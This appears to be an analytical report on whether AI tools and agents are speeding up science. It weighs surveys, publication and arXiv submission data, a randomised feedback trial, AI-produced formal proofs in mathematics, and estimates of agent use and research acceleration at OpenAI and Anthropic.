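Researchers at the best-known universities use coding agents more than those at other universities, and company researchers have better access to AI tools than academics. In Wiley's survey, 58% of corporate researchers said their organisation provided AI tools, compared with 40% of all respondents. Corporate researchers thought AI outperformed people in 50% of use cases, compared with 30% overall. Better access may have taught them what AI can do, but companies may also employ more people in jobs that suit AI.

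*Translating AI into scientific impact* found the largest citation gains at institutions with intermediate AI capability, but this is weak evidence about today's tools. The sample includes only institutions with a long record of AI research, so "intermediate" means the middle of a strong group, and most small universities are left out. The study also measures whether papers outside computer science cite AI research, which scientists can do without using AI. Finally, it counts citations over five years, so its results mostly reflect work from before ChatGPT.

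OpenAI's lottery in August could provide much better evidence. It assigned the first places at random among eligible applicants, so winners and losers should have been similar beforehand. Researchers could compare how many findings each group produces over the following years, at rich and poor universities separately. If winners gained more at poor universities than at rich ones, money for access would do the most good there. If they gained less, poor universities would probably also need training, data or technical staff. Some losers will have bought their own subscriptions, so the comparison would measure the benefit of a free place, which is what a funder would want to know.

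### Delays that serve a purpose

OpenAI argues that scientists should adopt AI quickly for the sake of fairness as well as progress, because otherwise a few companies and wealthy laboratories would get most of the benefit. Delay also does harm that nobody records. For example, when a drug arrives a year late, the patients who would have taken it rarely know that it could have arrived sooner.

The case for caution is strongest in biology. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give somebody who wanted to build a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere. The topic of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the disease-causing organism, and the developers of captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also argues that it had to choose between a broad block and withholding the model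 from everybody for weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the company's later loosening of the block as a careful bet.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's judgment of how dangerous its own model was. A temporary block was still reasonable, provided that Anthropic used the time to set up access for legitimate researchers, which it did. Releasing a dangerous model early could have caused deaths, while an unnecessary block would only have denied biologists a better tool for some months.

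The vaccine example is also a reason to replace the block with checks on who researchers are and where they work. These checks should do better than a classifier if it can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker by what they ask. Once the checks exist, keeping a biologist waiting because nobody has read the application no longer protects anyone. Anthropic could publish waiting times so that applicants can tell whether a delay is due to a security check or a backlog.

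The same test is useful for slower institutions. Oversight of patients' records protects people who can't take their data back after a leak, and a university should complete that oversight before it gives AI access to the records. A lottery for free accounts protects nobody and only rations money. The export controls are harder to judge. Nineteen days is a short time to investigate a serious flaw, but the controls had little benefit if, as Anthropic maintained, attackers could get the same help from other models.

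Universities often lose time by applying the strictest rule to everybody. An astronomer who analyses public telescope images doesn't need to wait for a decision about hospital data. Her university could let her use an agent on those images immediately, in an account with no access to confidential data, while the hospital and its lawyers take as long as they need.

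## Whether time saved becomes scientific results

An AI agent will probably save time for an astronomer whose university approves it early. She may spend that time on an idea she would otherwise have dropped, on another minor paper from the same data, or on checking the agent's work. Researchers can use surveys to estimate the hours saved and databases to count papers, but nobody has a good count of discoveries. The evidence on results is therefore more indirect than the evidence on use.

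### Seven hours a week

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Someone who now finishes a 45-hour week's work in 38 hours has time for about 18% more work.

The study, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, also analysed 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models, but only its survey covers time saved. To find the scientific exchanges, the researchers removed those for private or educational purposes, kept the occupations that do most research, and applied a classifier. Scientists used Gemini more than most other occupations, relative to their numbers. The researchers' inventory of over 2,600 specialised models covers tools missing from Gemini's logs, and the surveyed scientists used such models about as much as coding assistants.

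The seven hours is the respondents' own estimate, and nobody timed their work to check it. Each respondent had to compare a real week with an imagined one without AI, which is difficult for anyone who has used it daily for a year. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

Among respondents who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking AI's output and 46% spend more than a quarter. Checking therefore takes up at least 16% of the saved time on average (0.46 × 25% + 0.43 × 10%), or about an hour of the seven, if people who save a lot of time spend the same share of it checking as the rest. The average could be far higher, because "more than a quarter" would include anyone who spends nearly all the saved time checking. The survey figures don't show whether respondents had already subtracted checking time from their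 estimated savings.

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, reports that health and life scientists spend the largest share of their saved time on checking. A computer scientist can check a program by reading and running it, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it. That check is an experiment, so it has to wait in the same queue as other experiments.

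The backlog of untested hypotheses seems to be growing. About 41% of respondents said theirs had grown, while about 25% said theirs had shrunk. And 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

The survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI, whose backlogs may have grown too. Only about a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses in these backlogs, though he suspects many are worth considering. A long list can even be useful, because a laboratory that tests the best ten of 30 ideas should discover more than a laboratory with only ten ideas to test, provided it can tell which are best.

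About half of the respondents also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, although most reported broader research agendas. Scientists also have other reasons to be cautious. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* cites a survey of members of a large American scientific society, in which 69% thought that projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on research. If a scientist uses seven spare hours to finish a safe paper sooner, science may gain little from the time saved.

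### Careers and topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the longest record of output in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI methods and applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. They also led their first research project 1.37 years earlier.

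"AI" here mostly means older machine learning. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. Large language models appear only in the last few years, and Hao and colleagues call their results for that period preliminary.

The career advantages are correlated with AI use, but AI may not cause them. A scientist with a large group and plenty of data is more likely to use machine learning and would probably publish a lot without it. The advantages remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't account for everything that leads someone to take up AI.

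The way the study identifies users may also exaggerate the difference. If one AI paper were enough to make a scientist a user, and AI papers were scattered at random across science, someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as a user, and someone with ten papers only a 7% chance. Users would then be more productive than non-users even if AI had no effect.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the diameter of the region each sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. They also found 22% less engagement between scientists in the work that followed AI papers.

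The study's first result shows that AI papers cluster more than other papers in the same fields. This is probably because AI needs data, and the researchers found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of it. Many accounts take the result to mean that AI has narrowed science as a whole, but that would happen only if AI drew scientists away from other topics. For most of the period, AI was used in fewer than one paper in a hundred, so any such effect would have been small.

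### How many more manuscripts

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers used a detector to look for signs of AI in each abstract, and counted an author as having adopted AI from the first month the detector found them. After that month, adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on the biology archive bioRxiv, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers mostly social science. All of these papers predate reasoning models, and the researchers say they have not shown that AI caused the increase.

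Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the study dates adoption. Even a detector that flagged 20% of papers at random would make output seem to rise after an author's first flagged paper. By definition, the month before the first flag contains no flagged papers. Busy months are more likely to contain one, so the month before tends to be slow, with about 80% of the author's normal output. Later months are normal, so output seems to rise by 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25), though the author's habits haven't changed.

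The same thing happened with real papers. Renault and colleagues got an average rise of 43% when they rebuilt the arXiv analysis, and 45% when they replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". The original detector produced a rise of 12% even on papers from before ChatGPT existed.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the distortion is real but argue that it explains only part of the rise. They repeated the analysis with methods that remove or account for the distortion. They ran two of these tests with both a lenient and a strict setting of the detector, so each produced two results.

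| Comparison | Rise in adopters' output |
|---|---|
| Original arXiv estimate | 36% |
| Adopters compared with authors flagged at random at the same rate | 13% or 20% |
| Output of 2023 adopters in early 2024 compared with early 2022 | 17% or 25% |
| Adopters compared with a group that includes later adopters | 7% |

The lenient detector flagged 14.7% of papers. By the reasoning above, that rate alone would create an apparent rise of 17%, about half of the original 36%. A true association of 7% to 25% therefore seems more plausible. Each of the new comparisons has a weakness. For example, the one between 2022 and 2024 has no control group, so it includes any general growth in submissions. None of them shows that AI caused the increase, because scientists may start using AI when they have a lot to write up.

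### Submissions since the arrival of agents

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted submissions to arXiv instead of using detectors. From January 2022 to November 2025, submissions outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year, about the archive's historical rate, so chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in those fields. But from December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend. The rise came within a few months of the release of models that could work alone for long periods.

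The years when submissions stayed flat provide evidence on the dispute over manuscripts. If a quarter of authors had taken up language models and each had written 36% more papers, total submissions would have risen by 9%, which should have been noticeable. If each had written 7% more, the total would have risen by less than 2%, too little to distinguish from the usual monthly variation.

The acceleration in 2026 depended heavily on the field.

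| Field (excluding papers also listed in computer science) | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Statistics | 15% | 38% |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4% | 22% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| Experimental particle physics | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

The figures compare January to September with the same months of the previous year. The two branches of particle physics make the most useful comparison because they share conferences, funders and publishing habits. Output accelerated among theorists but not among experimenters. However, both branches produced about 15% more than expected from their own earlier trends. The experimenters' figure is much less certain because their trend was noisy.

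Fields in which researchers can do nearly everything at a desk accelerated most, which roughly matches Anthropic's scenarios for statistics and chemistry. The pattern doesn't match the one survey of coding agent use that Contaldi could compare. In that survey, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular agent and economists were among the most likely. How much of a field's central work AI can do seems to matter more than how many of its researchers have installed a particular tool.

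The number of single-author papers grew especially fast, rising by 71% in condensed matter physics and by 44% in quantitative biology, even though total output in quantitative biology fell. Submission records don't include authors' career stages, so we can't tell from them whether professors are now doing alone what they once did with students. In older data, Hao and colleagues found an average of 1.99 junior scientists on teams that used AI and 2.89 on teams that didn't. If agents strengthen this pattern, the increase in papers could come with less training for junior scientists.

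For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft under his direction in 3.75 hours. He estimates that the same analysis would normally have taken at least a working week. But the analysis used public data that a program could download, and few laboratories have all their data in that form.

The timing and the differences between fields are good evidence, but not proof, that agents contributed to the surge. Something else could have affected theoretical fields in early 2026, although Contaldi knows of no other cause. He also counts major and trivial results equally.

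### Whether the papers say anything new

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that AI had changed the content of science. They examined 2.5 million full-text papers published between 2015 and 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each feature they measured, from vocabulary to research team size, they checked whether the trend changed after 2022.

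The variety of words and topics in papers mostly did not change course after 2022. Although 796 of 14,484 common words became markedly more frequent, the variety of words within papers continued its earlier trend. The researchers measured the variety of topics by comparing the terminology of randomly chosen pairs of papers. Topic variety was flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell steadily throughout the period, starting long before ChatGPT. In health and life sciences it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of that drop disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

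They did find that reference lists in health and life sciences began to lengthen faster, and that teams of computer scientists in Asia began to grow faster. Computer scientists also published more papers, though Contaldi's figures suggest that the increase came from the boom in AI research itself.

The study describes trends and can't establish their cause. It has only three years of data after 2022, which makes a gradual change hard to detect, and it doesn't cover papers written with the agents of 2026. The claim in its title is fair for chatbots, but it is too early to apply it to agents. The study's measures could also miss a burst of discovery, because a paper reporting a cure for a disease could have ordinary vocabulary and an average number of references.

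Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, reach the gloomier conclusion that new papers increasingly overlap with recent ones. They searched 300 papers a year in each of eight fields for passages close in meaning to passages in 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. Because the comparison sample stayed the same size, growth in the literature couldn't create more matches. The matching share of text rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one match. The number of paired passages that made essentially the same scientific point rose from about 26 a year to 139.

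Both studies can be right. Two random papers from a large discipline have almost nothing in common, so the average similarity between papers hardly changes when a few more of them repeat a passage from elsewhere. Doron-Arad and Mossel searched for those repeats. The increase they found began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so language models can't have started it. Language models may have strengthened it by spreading stock phrasing, but the study doesn't separate that effect from other causes. A paper can also describe its methods in familiar words and still report a new result.

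### Randomised trials

All of these studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, or one period with another. A randomised trial avoids self-selection because chance decides who gets the AI.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, which tested AI feedback. In 2024, the team generated AI reviews of arXiv preprints and, for a randomly chosen half, emailed the reviews to the authors. The analysis covers 31,020 papers. Over the next month, authors who received a review posted 12.55% more revised versions than those who did not.

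That percentage is an increase from a low base, because few authors revise a preprint in any given month. The difference was 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 reviews. Many authors may never have opened the email, so the effect on those who read the review was probably larger. Some of the effect may have come from getting any email about the paper, since the other authors got none.

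This is causal evidence about revisions, not discoveries, and the models date from early 2024. Wang and colleagues found clear effects among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, but not among established authors or those in English-speaking countries. If better models show the same pattern, AI feedback would help most where colleagues' advice is hardest to get.

We could learn more from trials of access to AI, but neither Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code nor OpenAI's lottery for free accounts has yet produced results on scientific output. In May 2025, MIT disavowed a much-cited 2024 study that had reported large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, saying it had no confidence in the data. Despite the lack of trial results, 98% of the scientists surveyed by Liao and colleagues expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

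### Work at the bench

The queue of untested hypotheses will shorten only if experiments get faster or scientists get better at choosing which ones to run. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do physical research, most of them at their workplaces, and found three obstacles to using AI in that work. A mistake can have serious consequences, as when a neuroscientist implants sensors in a rodent's brain. A screen or keyboard is hard to use in a clean room or a forest. And much of the skill is manual. A physicist who assembles fuel capsules for fusion experiments can feel when one is wrong, but nobody has written that knowledge down for a model to learn.

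Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these obstacles are, but they suggest that many experiments would be no faster with a better chatbot. The interviewees mostly wanted AI to work in the background, tracking unfinished tasks, organising a laboratory's records or warning them when their attention lapsed. Such help could prevent failed experiments, which would save more time than drafting the paper faster.

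Automated laboratories go further by replacing some of the handwork. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2024, other chemists re-examined the patterns and argued that none of the materials was new, partly because the automated analysis had misidentified known compounds as new.

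Once the robots had sped up making samples, checking them became the bottleneck. If an expert needs half a day to confirm what each sample is, 41 samples take about 20 working days, longer than the robots took to make them. A laboratory that automates its experiments therefore has to improve its checking at the same rate, or its results will be doubtful.

Most experiments are also harder to automate than mixing powders. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many groups. Hou and colleagues add that robotic arms for handling liquids are inflexible and are rare in universities, where people still do this work by hand.

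### Peer review

Other scientists also have to check a result, and their time is limited. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. These led to nearly 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). arXiv doesn't referee papers, but volunteers check that each one belongs there. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that large numbers of weak papers from a few authors have delayed good ones by days or weeks.

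On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month while it improves its procedures. The limit will probably stop the most extreme cases without reducing the total much. In mathematics, where growth was fastest, only 23.5% of September's papers had an author who submitted three or more that month. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the field's growth to an increase in the number of authors. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in the whole of the previous October.

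The number of mathematics papers on arXiv has grown faster than the number of authors who could review them. In September 2025, 8,267 people wrote 3,945 papers. A year later, 13,536 people wrote 8,203. If every paper needed two reviews and the authors shared the work equally, each would have had to write 0.95 reviews for the first month's papers and 1.21 for the second's, an increase of 27%. The burden on experienced reviewers would rise by more if many of the new authors aren't yet qualified to review.

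Reviewers and editors can also no longer treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Editors may now rely more on famous names and universities, which would hurt the researchers who gain most from AI's help with English.

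AI can take over some of the checking. ChatAI describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with fabricated references rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. A program can look up every reference in a paper within minutes, so journals could catch most of these before a person reads the paper. Judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion is much harder to automate, but some reviewers leave that to AI too. Contaldi cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI.

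### Which view the results support

Few of these findings fit only one of the three views. The table gives the view that each supports best.

| Finding | AI covered | Evidence | View it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hours saved a week | Tools up to mid-2026 | Self-reports | Slow adoption is the constraint |
| Growing backlogs and time spent checking | Tools up to mid-2026 | Self-reports | Experiments and checking set the pace |
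| More papers and citations for AI users, on clustered topics | Mostly older machine learning | Correlation | None clearly |
| More manuscripts from users of language models | Chatbots up to mid-2024 | Correlation | Slow adoption, weakly |
| Few breaks in trend after 2022 | Chatbots up to 2025 | Description of trends | Experiments and checking, or overstated ability |
| Slightly more revisions after AI feedback | Models of early 2024 | Randomised trial | Slow adoption, very weakly |
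| Surge in papers in desk-based fields | Agents of 2025–26 | Timing and comparison of fields | Experiments and checking set the pace |

The arXiv surge is the most informative because it bears on all three. If scientists had simply been too slow to use chatbots, the number of papers should have risen as chatbots spread between 2023 and 2025. Outside computer science, it rose no faster than before. It accelerated only after more capable models arrived, which supports the sceptics' view of the chatbot years and suggests that the earlier models could do less of the work than enthusiasts believed.

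The surge counts against the sceptics' view of current models, since scientists in theoretical fields now seem able to finish papers they couldn't finish before, or at least not as quickly. They adapted in months rather than decades, as those who blame slow adoption would expect once the tools are good enough and the work needs no laboratory.

For experimental science, the evidence favours the second view. Submissions in experimental particle physics grew more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, those in quantitative biology fell, and scientists report a backlog of untested hypotheses. Even in theoretical fields, the gain so far is in the number of papers, and reviewers have not yet established how many are correct and worth reading.

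## Mathematics and AI companies, the fastest adopters

Among the fields Contaldi compared, mathematics had the fastest growth in papers. It is also the field where a computer can do most of the checking, and mathematicians need no laboratory. AI companies also have few barriers because their researchers work on computers, use the newest models before anybody else, and are free to change their own procedures. These two settings should show how fast people can put AI to use when they face few barriers.

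### How computers check proofs

Lean is a proof assistant in which an author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program then confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. Mathematicians call translating an ordinary proof into such a language "formalisation". Fluent prose can hide a gap in an ordinary proof but not in a formal one, so Lean is especially useful for checking the work of language models.

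People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a faulty definition counted every odd number as prime, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, lists this kind of mistranslation among the risks of AI.

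Even so, reading a statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading a long proof. The earlier example of a ten-hour task follows a general rule. If a task takes T hours by hand, an AI attempt succeeds with probability p, and a person needs c hours to check it, the attempt saves time only if

c < pT.

When c is close to zero, even a model that rarely succeeds is worth using if the computing is affordable. At a success rate of 1%, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and Lean can reject the failures without anybody reading them. A biologist with 300 candidate explanations might have to run an experiment for each one.

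Easy checking also helps developers improve the models. They can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and train it using feedback from Lean. The Leiden working group thinks this is why AI companies took such an interest in mathematics. As a result, mathematicians get models that are unusually good at their work and an unusually easy way to check the models' output.

### The proofs of 2026

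In April, Fields medallist Terence Tao predicted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematics would soon feel very different. Scientific American reports that an OpenAI system solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in late spring. Yet many mathematicians at the field's international congress in July still said AI was only a limited help in their own research, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

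Less than seven weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes of a million dollars each. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours.

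Two other projects that autumn started from existing human proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, led by one researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of the theorem. The company published the proof in September. On 26 October, Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's staff and dozens of agents needed 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

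On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community checked it in several independent ways and certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Referees can take months or years to check a long, difficult conventional proof.

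AI companies produced all of these results, so they are better evidence of what AI can do than of how mathematicians use it. A university mathematician can't run thousands of agents on an unreleased model, so this ability doesn't count as overhang.

Papers give better evidence of use. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). In the Peking University study of papers since 2023, only 0.1% contained a disclosure. Part of the difference must come from greater openness, since the Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to include a section on the tools they used. A disclosure also doesn't show how much AI helped. In Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), one mathematician describes using AI to prove and formalise new theorems,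 but also to proofread drafts. The November figure is still a sign of very fast uptake in a field where many people called AI a limited help in July.

Some mathematicians also refuse to use AI. One supporter of the Leiden Declaration, quoted by the University of Edinburgh, works on ideas without AI, comparing them to children who need years to grow. A survey would record this as unused capability, but training or a free account wouldn't change the decision not to use AI.

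### What did not speed up

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), which 25 Fields medallists signed, appeared three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems and could speed up genuine study, but they regard a solved problem as a proxy for understanding. In the past, settling a famous problem took a new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until they could teach it to students. AI can now supply the solution without the understanding that used to come with it. The medallists fear that companies rush out results before anybody has isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work.

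The Riemann proof shows that computers can check a proof long before people understand it. The first release had 17 million lines, which would take almost 24 years to read at one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year. Five days later, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, which would take a little over five weeks at the same pace. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer. But a reader who has followed every step may still not know why the theorem is true or where else the method might work.

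Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections won't hold up over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that the classification of finite simple groups was already too much for one person to absorb. His example is good, especially since Axiom's agents found mistakes that human readers had missed. However, every part of the classification had human authors who understood it and could answer questions, while a long AI proof may have no such person, so somebody has to learn it well enough to do so afterwards.

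Universities give little reward for explaining mathematics. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn mathematicians academic credit comparable to what they have traditionally earned for proving open problems. Hiring committees would find explanations harder to compare than theorems, and AI can help write explanations too. But if committees keep rewarding only proofs, they will be rewarding the part of the job that AI has made easiest.

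A Lean proof also can't establish who deserves credit, because it doesn't record where its ideas came from. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had been using AI to study similar equations and published their results a few hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. According to The Straits Times, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing about their research and copied an unusual method the two had worked on for months. OpenAI said it had not seen their work. A dispute like this may take months to settle, even if computers can check the proof within hours.

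It is also unclear who should count as an author. The Leiden Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people, but OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Responsibility is a more practical problem than credit, because someone has to answer questions and correct mistakes, and a model can't be held responsible for doing so.

Young mathematicians have the most to lose from the faster pace. A doctoral student may spend years on a problem that a company then solves in days. In Elisabeth Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Tao says the rush is hurting people at this stage. By the time of that interview, OpenAI had released more than 350 findings across many fields. Tao and others want universities to put more weight on oral defences, where students must show they understand their own theses. The medallists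 add that supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and that an answer from AI defeats this purpose.

The profession's institutions responded at two very different speeds. The Leiden Declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference and appeared nine months later, after extensive consultation. It reflects the technology of May 2026, before the autumn's major proofs. The medallists drafted their statement in about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. Over 7,000 people had signed it by 18 September. New rules for degrees, hiring and journals take longer than signing a statement, because thousands of departments and editors must agree to them.

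### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

At AI companies, the people who build the models also use them for research. OpenAI estimates how long each task delegated to an agent would take a person and whether the agent finished it unaided. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

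By the rule above, a three-hour task in March was worth giving to an agent only if a person could check the result in under 41 minutes. By October, the limit had doubled to 83 minutes. The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with two from a Russian account of it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

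| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Researchers can raise the average success rate by delegating different tasks. If they gave agents as many monitoring tasks as coding tasks from the bottom row, the agents would succeed at 52% of the combined tasks. With three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would be 65.5%. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may explain some of the improvement since March. But learning what to delegate is also a form of adoption, and a laboratory could benefit from it without a better model.

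Agents' working hours grew much faster than their success rates. In May, agents did half an eight-hour workday per researcher per day, and by October they did 5.7 workdays. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. But the extra hours don't translate directly into results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months to September. OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it had also given researchers more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

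Use is uneven even within OpenAI. At list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. That spread is at least as wide as the one among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, where someone at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median. Lack of access can't explain the spread at OpenAI. Some jobs probably suit agents better, and some people have probably learned to manage them better.

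People still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers working on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff generally thought they were better than the agents at choosing research directions, but one doubted this would last.

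OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team at 60% strength with agents produces as much as a full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.67. This estimate assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and it relies on answers about a hypothetical trade. Even so, the estimated gain in output is much smaller than the elevenfold rise in agents' hours.

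### Anthropic's pace of development

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate another model's contribution, but the same bias in both months wouldn't by itself produce so steep a rise.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how this affects the pace of progress. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and rules out faster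 growth in training compute as the cause.

If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the pace could have risen only to 1.35 under Amdahl's law. If faster research translates directly into faster progress, most of the gain must therefore come from work that people lead with Claude's help. METR's interviews support this, since staff said that AI mainly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

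Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that they felt about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI. METR regards such answers as very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict its estimate. If AI made people 12 times as fast at just under half of their work and no faster at the rest, they would work about 1.8 times as fast overall.

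METR's estimate has weaknesses too. It relies on benchmarks that are easy to score, and scores on these may rise faster than the models' usefulness. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. And Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help competitors go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves outsiders dependent on METR's judgment, which is easier to trust because METR accepts no payment for its evaluations.

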